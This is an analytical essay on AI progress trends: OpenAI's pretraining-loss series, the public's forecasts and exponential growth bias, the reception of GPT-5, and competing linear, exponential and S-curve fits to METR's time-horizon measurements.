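The graph shows that loss was nearly flat between GPT-4 and the models of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, interprets this as little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). He makes an exception for the larger GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, released 14 months later. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and kept falling through GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model.

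The fall from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model is 0.15, almost twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki attributes the steep part of the curve mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and partly to AI doing some of the research.

The reports of late 2024 were right about pretraining. The base models on which OpenAI built its products hardly improved by this measure in almost three years. But the results for GPT-4.5 and the models of 2026 suggest that pretraining had not reached a permanent limit. The larger GPT-4.5 predicted text better, as expected from the scaling laws, and the loss fell again in 2026 even though the supply of internet text was still limited.

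This doesn't rule out a shortage of text as part of the cause. Developers may have overcome it with model-generated text or with training methods that extract more from each page. OpenAI has not said how much either contributed. A forecast that treated the supply of web text as a hard limit on pretraining would have been wrong either way.

### One input stalled while overall capability sped up

The stall did little to hold back the best models. Epoch AI calculated that reasoning models improved by 14 ECI points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. It fitted one straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out and another through the 10 equivalent non-reasoning models. Reasoning models also started from a higher level. Their line was almost five points above the other in mid-September 2024 and more than eight points above it by the end of February 2025.

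Comparing OpenAI's models with one another is more direct, because the log-perplexity series covers the same company. The next table compares changes in pretraining loss with changes in ECI. The value for GPT-5.6 Sol is approximate because it rests on a remark by Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, that MAI-2 Base is in the same range.

| From | To | Fall in log-perplexity | Rise in ECI |
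|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023 version) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.08 | 13 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | little | 27 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | little | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | up to about 0.09 | 8 |

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are the most useful pair to compare. Their base models predicted OpenAI's code about equally well, yet GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher, which is most of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Little of that gain can have come from better next-token prediction. Reasoning and other post-training are the obvious explanation, though the base model could also have improved on things other than code, which the test would have missed.

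The flat stretch in pretraining also includes both the year after GPT-4, when the index was flat, and most of 2025, when the record on the index rose by about a point a month. A forecaster who had seen OpenAI's internal graph in real time could not have told these periods apart.

The return of pretraining progress in 2026 is also hard to see on the index. From o1 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's standard models gained about 11 points a year with almost no help from pretraining. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while pretraining was improving quickly, they gained about 13 or 14 points a year. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each score, often two or three points in either direction.

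One plausible explanation is that gains from reasoning training started to shrink, as Epoch AI's researchers had expected, and gains from better pretraining replaced them. Another is that the index doesn't measure much of what the new base models made possible. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and that "groundbreaking results" began once it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. An index made of benchmarks with known answers may not measure this kind of improvement well.

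Mowshowitz, in thezvi, doubts that the timing alone shows the lower loss caused the mathematical results, because much else about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A forecaster who predicted the loss perfectly would therefore still be unsure what a model could do.

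### How reliable is the series?

One reason for caution is that progress on code need not match progress on other text. OpenAI used its own code because its researchers rely on that test most. If the company put more code into its training data in 2026, the loss on this test could fall faster than the model improved in general. Pachocki concedes that the ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they were trained on.

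The change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and thezvi raises the concern that the graph may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new one with GPT-4o, in May 2024. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and GPT-4's errors on it add up to 91, which is an average loss of 0.91. If the new tokenizer cuts the passage into 95 tokens, an equally good model has the same total error but a higher average:

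$$\frac{91}{95} \approx 0.96$$

The model would look worse by 0.05, more than half the real gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The flat stretch after GPT-4 might therefore hide some progress. The switch could not have caused the fall in 2026, though, because it happened almost two years earlier. Suleyman suggests that developers instead report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text in bytes and so doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

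The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small. A small sample can still be useful for comparing models, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually hard passage raises all their losses. The comparison could mislead if the sample is unrepresentative, for example if it happens to favour something that only the newest models learned.

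Nobody knows the floor on the loss either, and without it we can't say how large the improvement of 2026 was. If a perfect model would have a loss of 0.60 on this text, GPT-4 was 0.31 above the floor and the 0.76 model is 0.16 above it, so OpenAI has removed about half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, it has removed only a quarter. Pachocki expects visible progress to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a future flattening of this curve will be even harder to interpret than the last one.

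Finally, the measure leaves out reasoning. OpenAI states that working through a problem at length does not reduce a model's perplexity, though it greatly increases what the model can do. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers also point out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. The series is therefore useful evidence about pretraining at one company but, by itself, a poor measure of AI progress.

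Along with this series, journalists' reports from 2024 and estimates of GPT-5's training computation support the case for a stall. The size of the recovery is less certain because the main evidence for it is OpenAI's graph, and Microsoft's single result does not show a trend.

### What the sceptics got right and wrong

The sceptics identified a real problem before OpenAI published any evidence of it. They were right that developers could not keep getting the same gains from larger pretraining runs, at least with the chips and methods of 2024. Sutskever's prediction that researchers would have to look elsewhere was particularly good, as most of the next year's progress came from reasoning training. This evidence also does not refute Marcus's claim that scaling alone would not produce AGI, because developers did not rely on scaling alone.

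It was a mistake to infer a general plateau from trouble in one stage of training, though an understandable one, because larger pretraining runs had driven so much of the earlier progress that many people equated pretraining gains with AI progress. But o1-preview had been public for two months when the debate began, and OpenAI's results for it already pointed to another way to improve models. Altman's reply was right about overall progress, but it gave outsiders no way to know that pretraining, which his company measured closely, was in a long flat stretch.

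A forecaster who took the stall as the general pace would have badly underestimated later progress. Extending Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a record score of about 144, while Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. It was just as easy to overreact to the new method. The record rose by six points in the three months between o1-mini and o1, and a straight line through those two models gives about 176 for June 2026, almost 14 points too high.

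## What the public expects, and the reception of GPT-5 in August 2025

The people who argued in 2024 about whether AI progress had hit a wall were mostly specialists. O'Neill and colleagues argue that people in general make a simpler mistake, which is to expect progress to follow a straight line. Surveys can test that claim only roughly, because pollsters rarely ask the public what shape of progress it expects. Answers to the closest questions suggest that expectations are mixed.

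### How fast people expect AI to improve

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults in March 2026. When asked about the pace of AI development, 51% said it was moving faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Women were more likely than men to answer faster (56% against 45%), while age made little difference except among the oldest.

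So about six times as many people had underestimated the pace as had overestimated it. But we can't tell from the answers what pace people had expected. Someone who expected linear progress and someone who expected none could both answer "faster". The 38% may include people who expected rapid acceleration and think they got it.

A poll from May 2026 is even less useful for this purpose. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 2% too slow. These answers measure whether people like the pace, not whether they expect exponential progress or a plateau.

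The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. The public group began with about 1,400 people, weighted to match the US population. Many had taken part in earlier studies, and the group is probably more interested in forecasting than most Americans.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' forecasts from April and May 2026 of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Panelists predicted the longest horizon by the end of 2026 and the year in which a model would reach eight hours. The table compares each group's median predicted year for reaching eight hours with two extrapolations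 from that group's 2026 forecast.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours on a straight line | Eight hours with steady doubling | Group's own forecast for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | spring 2029 | end of 2027 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | autumn 2028 | autumn 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | summer 2028 | autumn 2027 | 2028 |

The public's forecast for 2026 was only slightly lower than the other groups' and implied a doubling in a little over eight months. But the public expected the next five-hour increase to take about a decade, eight years longer than it would at a linear pace. The experts also expected slower than linear progress. Only the superforecasters' forecast was close to linear, and no group expected steady doubling.

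The median answers to the two questions may have come from different people, so together they may not show how any one person expected progress to go. People may also have answered the questions separately without noticing that their answers fit together badly, and some may have expected a real slowdown. Still, if the public's medians describe a path at all, it is a quick rise followed by a very slow one. Three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes was already above the public's median for December.

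The public's forecasts also changed the least. The panel predicted AI's impact on society by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, using a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average forecast rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 (from 7.18 to 7.25) among the public.

The public seems to expect faster progress when asked other questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances by 2030. Even in the survey's "slow" scenario, AI completes half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. This is consistent with the answer of 2037, because half is a lower bar than 80%, but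 it gives a rather different impression of what people expect.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that in an earlier wave of the institute's panel, the public expected generative AI to assist with 10% of US work hours by 2030, while experts expected 18%. The public's lower forecast might reflect doubts about employers more than doubts about the technology.

### Exponential growth bias

Research on exponential growth bias also suggests that people expect linear growth. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines the bias as the tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them by intuition.

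In the best-known experiment, from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of an exponentially growing series and asked for an intuitive guess at a later one. Ninety percent of the subjects guessed less than half the correct value.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give an example of such a series, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so the value for 1980 should be about 22,000. They describe people's guesses with this model:

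$$\hat{y} = y_{\text{last}} \cdot \left(\alpha e^{\beta b}\right)^{n}$$

Here $y_{\text{last}}$ is the last value shown, $b$ the true growth rate and $n$ the number of years ahead. $\beta$ is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and $\alpha$ is a multiplier that differs between people. Someone who judged growth perfectly would have a value of 1 for both. For most of the subjects in 1975, $\beta$ was about 0.2 with numbers and only 0.04 with graphs. In the example $b$ is 1, so a person with $\beta = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 1$ would guess

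$$148 \cdot e^{0.2 \times 5} \approx 402$$

which is less than 2% of the right answer. Simply repeating the last yearly increase of 93 would give 613. "Linear" is therefore a loose description of the error. Timmers and Wagenaar also point out that straight-line extrapolation can't explain how people handle shrinking series. When they ran series downwards, from large numbers to small ones, about a quarter of the students predicted correctly.

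Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, considers the 1975 experiment seriously flawed and criticises scientists for relying on it during the COVID-19 pandemic. The general finding doesn't depend on that experiment, though. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people with scatterplots and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

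People make the same error even when they have all the information they need. McKenzie and Liersch, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, told 99 students the monthly deposit and the interest rate on a savings account, and asked how much it would hold after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. Half of the students had to guess, and the others had a calculator. For $400 a month at 10% over 40 years, the median answer with a calculator was $211,200. The correct answer is about $2.4 million. Most of these students had added up the deposits and applied the 10% once:

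$$400 \times 12 \times 40 \times 1.1 = 211{,}200$$

Their answers therefore rose in a straight line, and the calculator didn't help.

Stango and Zinman looked for the bias in household finances, using surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. Respondents estimated the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate this implied. If the total is $1,200, the true rate is 35% rather than the seemingly obvious 20%, because the borrower pays off part of the debt every month and owes only about half of it on average. Of the respondents, 98% gave a rate that was too low, and households with a larger error borrowed more and saved less. McKenzie and Liersch doubt that this measures a failure to understand exponential growth, because people may just have forgotten that the debt shrinks.

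The way growth is presented also affects how much people underestimate it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves during the pandemic, and they underestimated more on ordinary axes than on logarithmic ones. *Intuition and exponential growth* compares two descriptions of the same fast-spreading disease. When told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% of people underestimated the later total, compared with 67% when told that cases doubled every three days. METR summarises its results as a doubling time, which is apparently easier to understand, though most people would still guess too low.

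None of these experiments was about AI. The students with the savings account knew that the interest rate would stay the same, so the exponential answer was correct, but time horizons may not keep doubling. On the ECI, a straight line has recently been a fairly good guide. The bias could lead someone looking at a graph of METR's horizons in minutes to underestimate what continued doubling implies. But most people have never seen that graph, and judge AI by the products they use and the news they read.

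### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-4 had been a large leap, so the name GPT-5 alone raised expectations. Altman raised them further by saying that the new model had scared him and was like having a PhD-level adviser on any topic, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

The press was unimpressed by GPT-5. *New Scientist* reported that the model's modest gains suggested progress was slowing. *The New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI did not get much better, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Within two days of the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of job losses were overhyped. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, found people in Washington already discussing the consequences of GPT-5's failure, although he did not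 consider the model a failure.

This was much the reaction that Leicht had feared from a plateau, except that the appearance of one was enough.

Some coverage was also careless. The *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on AGI. The paper updated the article after Brundage complained that it had left out the rest of his statement, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly.

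OpenAI made the reception worse by withdrawing its older models without warning, a decision it soon reversed. The launch also had technical faults, and users could not easily tell which version of the model was answering them. Users had good reason to be annoyed, but these problems are not evidence of how quickly AI was improving.

### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4

*New Scientist* based its verdict partly on the claim that, on many benchmarks, GPT-5 had gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked the reporter, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks he meant, he named MMLU and HumanEval. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, of which GPT-3 solved none, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

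The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was much smaller in percentage points than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (26 against 67), but only 33 points were left. GPT-4 failed on a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed on a fifth as many as GPT-4, so the second step was larger as a proportional reduction in failures. MMLU supports Wilkins better, since GPT-5's improvement there was smaller by both measures, but o3 had already nearly saturated that test.

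To avoid saturated tests, Epoch AI used different benchmarks for each generation, choosing ones that researchers cited widely at the time and that the older model had struggled with. It found dramatic gains both times. For three of the tests, it could not get scores for the original GPT-4 and used later versions of the model instead, so the real gain from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 was probably somewhat larger.

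This is good evidence that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, but weaker evidence that the two steps were equal. If an older model fails a test that researchers are discussing when the new model comes out, the new model is likely to show a large gain on it, whatever the underlying pace of progress. Epoch AI itself calls the method naive.

METR's time horizon is more helpful because it puts all the models on one scale. The horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the second step took five months less. Most early users of ChatGPT never used GPT-3, however. They remember the leap from GPT-3.5, which had a horizon of 36 seconds, to GPT-4, an increase of only eight- or ninefold.

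GPT-5 was also much cheaper than GPT-4 and could handle far longer documents. According to Obsolete, the price per million tokens fell from $37.50 to $3.44, and the longest input rose from 33,000 tokens to 400,000. GPT-5 was therefore not a disappointment by the standard of earlier generations, even though it probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5.

### How frequent releases change the impression

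Hardly anyone went directly from GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI had released o1, o3 and o3-pro in the meantime, and its competitors were releasing strong models almost every month. People compared GPT-5 with the best of these. The next table shows how much the size of the improvement depends on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with.

| Compared with | Released | Months before GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead in ECI points | Points per month |
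|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 29 | 24 | 0.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 8 | 7 | 0.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 2 | 2 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 1.3 |

GPT-5's lead shrinks from 24 points to about two, while the pace hardly changes. Each score could easily be off by two or three points, so the small differences in the last column don't mean much, and a two-point lead over o3-pro is barely distinguishable from no lead. A customer who already paid for o3-pro had good reason to find GPT-5 underwhelming. But the small improvement was not good evidence that progress had slowed, since models released two months apart would differ little even at a fast pace.

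OpenAI could have made the same progress look very different. If it had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, users would have seen the full 24-point gain in one day. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could also have given the name GPT-5 to o3. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the model beat earlier records on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests by more than ten percentage points. But the name "o3" meant little to most people, and many would not have guessed that the model was far more capable than the similarly named 4o.

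*Obsolete* doubts that any company will produce another moment like GPT-4's release unless it builds a system that can automate AI research, which it would have a strong incentive to keep secret. That may be too confident, since a company could hold a model back for other reasons and release it after a long gap.

A better argument for the critics is that learning to follow instructions made language models useful to ordinary people for the first time, a bigger change than the same gain in points would bring later. Obsolete accepts that fewer such thresholds remain as models improve. Equal gains in capability from one release to the next can therefore feel smaller each time.

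### Gains that ordinary users don't see

Seven months before GPT-5 came out, Lovely (2025) argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that models were improving mainly on tasks most people never give them. In June 2023, the best model did barely better than guessing on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. In September 2024, o1 scored higher than human experts, and in December o3 improved on that score by about 10%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real faults in software, the top score rose from 4.4% to almost 72% in a year.

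The ECI formula helps to explain why a chatbot user might miss all this. Suppose there are easy questions with a difficulty of 100 and hard ones with a difficulty of 145, both with a slope of 0.1. These values are made up, but the capability scores are real:

| Model | ECI | Easy questions answered correctly | Hard questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 93% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 99% | 62% |

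Over almost two and a half years, accuracy rises by only six percentage points for a person who asks easy questions, while the tool goes from nearly always failing to usually working for someone who asks hard ones. The easy-question user may also remember the remaining errors better than the correct answers. Lovely mentions chatbots that could not count the letters in "strawberry" while researchers were documenting expert-level results.

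News coverage did not make up for this. According to Lovely, many mainstream outlets did not mention o3 in the weeks after OpenAI announced it, while headlines in several large newspapers suggested that AI was slowing down. Lovely also writes Obsolete, so his two articles are not independent support for the argument.

In March 2026, seven months after the launch of GPT-5, only 8% of Americans thought AI was falling short of their expectations. If progress had become completely invisible, most people should have thought so. Either the press's verdict never reached most people, or they had other evidence by then. The argument that progress has become invisible fits daily life better. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that since April 2025 the share of people who used AI to research topics had risen from 37% to 51%, and the share who used it to analyse data from 17% to 27%. But the share who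 thought AI affected their daily lives "a lot" was 21% in both years. People can evidently notice that a technology is moving fast even when it doesn't affect their own lives much.

### Were the gains useful?

The critics' best reply is that scores don't matter if people can't do more with the new model. Obsolete takes this seriously. It cites an experiment by METR in which AI tools seem to have slowed programmers down even though they thought they were working faster, and another in which AI-written code passed automated tests but needed much more work before anyone could use it. The unchanged 21% in the Quinnipiac polls also supports the critics' argument. Altman, however, told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after GPT-5 came out, but he was not a neutral source, and a surge in the first weeks may not last.

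The objection explains well why people were disappointed, but it is weaker as evidence of a slowdown. If benchmarks exaggerate how useful GPT-5 is, they probably also exaggerated how useful earlier models such as o3 were, so the rate of progress could be unchanged. To show that progress had slowed, critics would need evidence that the gap between test scores and usefulness was growing.

Six months after the launch, someone who followed only OpenAI's top scores could still have made a case for a slowdown. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored about three points above GPT-5 on the ECI, a pace of roughly nine points a year. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, although the uncertainty in the scores could account for the difference. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a much cheaper model to train, came within three points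 of GPT-5.

That case became much harder to make in the spring. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 159 in April, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. By then the record had risen 12.5 points in the ten months since GPT-5. That is a rate of 15 points a year, slightly faster than the trend critics had thought was ending.

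## Straight lines, exponentials and S-curves fitted to METR's time horizons

Epoch AI's index has risen in nearly a straight line since late 2024, but METR's time horizon, measured in minutes, has grown far faster than linearly. METR calls the growth exponential. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania replied that the same data fit an S-curve that had already passed its midpoint. If they were right, forecasts that extended METR's trend would soon be far too high.

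### METR's trend and its doubling times

METR does fit a straight line, but to the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\ln h = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d$$

Here $h$ is a model's time horizon and $d$ is its release date. Equal steps in the logarithm multiply the horizon by equal factors, so this line becomes an exponential curve when the horizon is plotted in minutes. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / \beta_1$. For example, a slope $\beta_1$ of 0.0035 a day means growth of 0.35% a day and a doubling time of about 198 days.

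METR introduced the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with time horizons doubling about every seven months. According to METR, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line fitted to the horizons in minutes, and better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The table gives the doubling times METR published in January 2026, when it moved to a larger set of tasks. The last column converts the newer figures into growth per year.

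| Models released in | Old tasks | New tasks | Yearly growth (new tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023–2025 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024–2025 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

All three periods end with the same models, so the shorter doubling times mean that growth sped up. How much it sped up depends partly on which tasks METR uses. When METR changed its tasks, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes make the fitted line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR's intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap (129 to 211 days on the old tasks, 107 to 161 on the new ones), and it gives no interval for the period since 2024.

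The trend has continued since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

### A forecast from two points

Suppose a forecaster in February 2025 knew only two of METR's time horizons, 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 713 days later. What time horizon should the forecaster have expected for 5 February 2026, another 346 days later?

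A straight line gives

$$60 + 346 \times \frac{60 - 3.5}{713} \approx 87 \text{ minutes}$$

On an exponential curve, the rise from 3.5 to 60 minutes is about 4.1 doublings, which makes 174 days per doubling. Another 346 days allow almost two more:

$$60 \times 2^{346/174} \approx 238 \text{ minutes}$$

The exponential curve gives a horizon of about four hours for the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured the model's horizon at about 12 hours, three times the exponential forecast and eight times the linear one. The next table applies the same two curves to other models.

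| Model | Released | Straight line | Exponential | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 73 minutes | 1.9 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 82 minutes | 3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 87 minutes | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 104 minutes | 9 hours | about a work week |

Both curves were too low every time, but the straight line's error was much larger and grew faster. After less than six months, the line was too low by a factor of almost three.

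The measured values are not strictly comparable. According to METR (2026), in March it removed a penalty on steep curves that had mistakenly made every curve of success against task length slightly too shallow. This correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the January values for the earlier models do not. GPT-6 Astra's figure comes from the longer tasks that METR added in November. These differences are far too small to make the straight line fit the data.

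The exponential forecast is rather fragile because it depends on two points. GPT-4's horizon hardly moved during 2023, and METR put the November version at 3.6 minutes. Starting from that version would have given a doubling time of 117 days and an exponential forecast of almost eight hours for February 2026. The straight-line forecast would have risen only to about 100 minutes.

Errors in the two measurements matter even more. METR's interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most pessimistic combination gives an exponential forecast of 67 minutes, and the most optimistic gives 13.5 hours. Both extremes are unlikely, especially because the two models took largely the same tests, and an odd set of tasks would tend to shift both scores in the same direction. Still, a forecaster can't predict much from knowing that growth is exponential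 without a good estimate of its rate.

### Noise in the 12-hour measurement

METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and says we can't know whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

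METR fits a single success curve to easy and hard tasks together, so failures on easy tasks can raise a model's measured horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people a few minutes. A steep logistic curve allows almost no failures on such tasks, so the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by recalculating the fit as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results.

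The choice of tasks had a larger effect. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and leaving out the public ones cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons change by only 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that a few tasks simply have a large effect on the estimate, because almost all of the drop comes from a small group of machine-learning problems of a type Opus 4.6 is particularly good at.

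The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, or a factor of four when a researcher had to guess the length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its error was upwards. One method of correcting for this lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

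These errors matter a lot when comparing two models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second model was obviously better. The errors matter less for the long-run trend. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 7 hours rather than 12, the difference is about three-quarters of a doubling, which takes less than three months at the latest pace. But over a single year, an error of that size can easily make a steady trend look like it is accelerating.

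### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania replied by fitting a logistic curve directly to the horizon in minutes. They used METR's old tasks and the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that such a fit put it far in the future. On this curve, the horizon would gain fewer minutes each month after that date.

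The most recent data did look close to linear. On the old tasks, the horizon rose by 44 minutes from o3 to GPT-5 and by 35 minutes from GPT-5 to Codex-Max, with a little under four months between releases each time. Taken alone, those three models fit a straight line fairly well, and an S-curve is also close to straight around its midpoint.

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but METR's values allow a good estimate. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here is in early June 2025. The nearest models are OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which METR put at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, at 109. The curve must therefore have passed through roughly 100 minutes at its midpoint, so its ceiling must be around 200 minutes. The fit's typical error is only about five minutes, so the true ceiling is very unlikely to be much different.

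A model had already passed that ceiling when the paper appeared. In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the old tasks, but Ge and colleagues' list stops at Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5. This measurement alone would not have refuted the ceiling, because its interval ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours. But Opus 4.6 followed at 12 hours, 3.6 times the ceiling. Part of that gap comes from the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to a little over five hours, still less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. The work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is about 12 times the original ceiling.

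Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The later data are strong evidence against this particular S-curve, but they can't rule out a higher ceiling.

### Base models, reasoning and staggered S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which explains why an exponential trend might end. It treats a language model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

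$$h = \gamma_1 \cdot b(d) \cdot \left(1 + \gamma_2 \cdot r(d)\right)$$

$b$ is the ability of the base model and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for a model that doesn't reason. Both follow S-curves over time. The two multiply because reasoning helps a strong base model much more than a weak one.

In their fit, the base curve passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

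This version was more likely to fit the Opus 4.6 result, but it was probably too low as well. It stayed close to METR's long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every 196 days. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that trend gives a horizon of only about three and a half hours for February 2026. METR also found no levelling off in its November update, although only a few months had passed since the predicted turn.

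A theorem in the paper describes the general case. Ge and colleagues take $k$ technologies, each with an S-curve of the same shape and a midpoint $\alpha$ units of time after the previous one, and multiply them:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - i\alpha)}}$$

They prove, for $\alpha$ of at least 2, that the product has three phases. Before time 0, all the technologies grow exponentially, so their growth rates add up and the product grows like $e^{kx}$. Between time 0 and the last midpoint, one technology after another levels off. After the last midpoint, the product stays at or above a quarter of its maximum.

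If three technologies have midpoints at times 4, 8 and 12, the product's growth rate starts at about 3 per unit of time and falls to 2.5 at the first midpoint, 1.5 at the second and 0.5 at the third. Growth stops soon after. Someone who measured progress only briefly during the middle phase would see near-exponential growth and might not notice the slowing.

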